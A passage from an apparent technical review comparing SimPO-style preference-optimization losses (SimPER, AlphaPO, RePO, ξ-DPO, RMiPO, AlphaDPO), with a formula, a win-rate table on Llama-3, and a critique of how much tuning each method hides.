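$$r(x, y) = \beta \, \frac{1 - \bar\pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

As α approaches 0, this becomes SimPO's reward. With α = 1 the reward falls in proportion to the perplexity, and with α = −1 it rises in proportion to the inverse perplexity, as in SimPER. Each response's gradient has an extra factor of $\bar\pi^{-\alpha}$, so a positive α gives improbable responses more weight and a negative α gives them less.

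SimPER is therefore a special case of AlphaPO, up to the scale of the gradient. When α = −1 and β approaches zero, the logistic function gives every pair the same weight, whatever γ is, which leaves SimPER's gradient. SimPER has no constants to tune because it fixes α, β and γ in advance.

Gupta and colleagues' results don't favor that choice of α. On Mistral-Instruct, a slightly positive α gave the best length-controlled win rate, and the win rate dropped more steeply on the negative side. But they kept β and γ fixed while varying α, so they didn't test SimPER itself. With PairRM labels and a tuned α, AlphaPO's length-controlled win rates on Llama-3 and Mistral were 7% to 10% higher than SimPO's in relative terms. With ArmoRM labels, the gain was 1.4 points on Llama-3 and 0.4 on Gemma-2.

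### Where the tuning went

The table compares the methods on Llama-3-Instruct with PairRM labels, the setting where all of them have scores. The label "SimPO" refers to that method's length-controlled win rate in the same comparison.

| | Main change to SimPO | Constants in the loss | Reference model | Length-controlled (%) | SimPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPER | geometric means replace their logarithms | none | no | 48.5 | 44.7 |
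| RePO | sharp cut-off | γ | no | 46.7 | 43.8 |
| ξ-DPO | ratio of averages, squared loss | ξ | no | 47.1 | 43.8 |
| RMiPO | margin from mutual information | β, γ_min, γ_max | no | 49.1 | 44.7 |
| AlphaDPO | margin from DPO's reward gap | β, γ, α | yes | 46.6 | 43.8 |
| AlphaPO | adjustable reward shape | β, γ, α | no | 45.4 | 42.1 |

All six score 2.8 to 4.4 points higher than SimPO, although some of them change the loss in opposite ways. Six unrelated improvements are unlikely to be worth almost the same amount. More likely, each group put more care into its own method than into SimPO. The comparisons also aren't independent, since RePO, ξ-DPO and AlphaDPO share one set of SimPO scores, and SimPER and RMiPO share another. The differences among the six are too small to rank them.

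Of these methods, only SimPER removes every constant from the loss, so the learning rate and the number of training steps control how far the policy moves. The others still rely on some tuning. RMiPO takes its limits from SimPO's search, and ξ-DPO replaces the choice of a margin with a choice between two percentiles. Fan and colleagues also took their learning rates from AlphaDPO's experiments, so their claim to avoid trial and error applies to ξ but not to the learning rate.

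It's also unclear how much these methods save compared with leaving SimPO's loss untuned. Fixing β = 10 and γ = 3 for every model and searching only the learning rate would take as many runs as SimPER. RePO's results with γ = 0.5 on three model families suggest that a fixed margin can work well across models, at least on AlpacaEval 2. Comparing SimPER with SimPO at one fixed setting would show whether SimPER's loss is better or SimPO's search was just larger than necessary.
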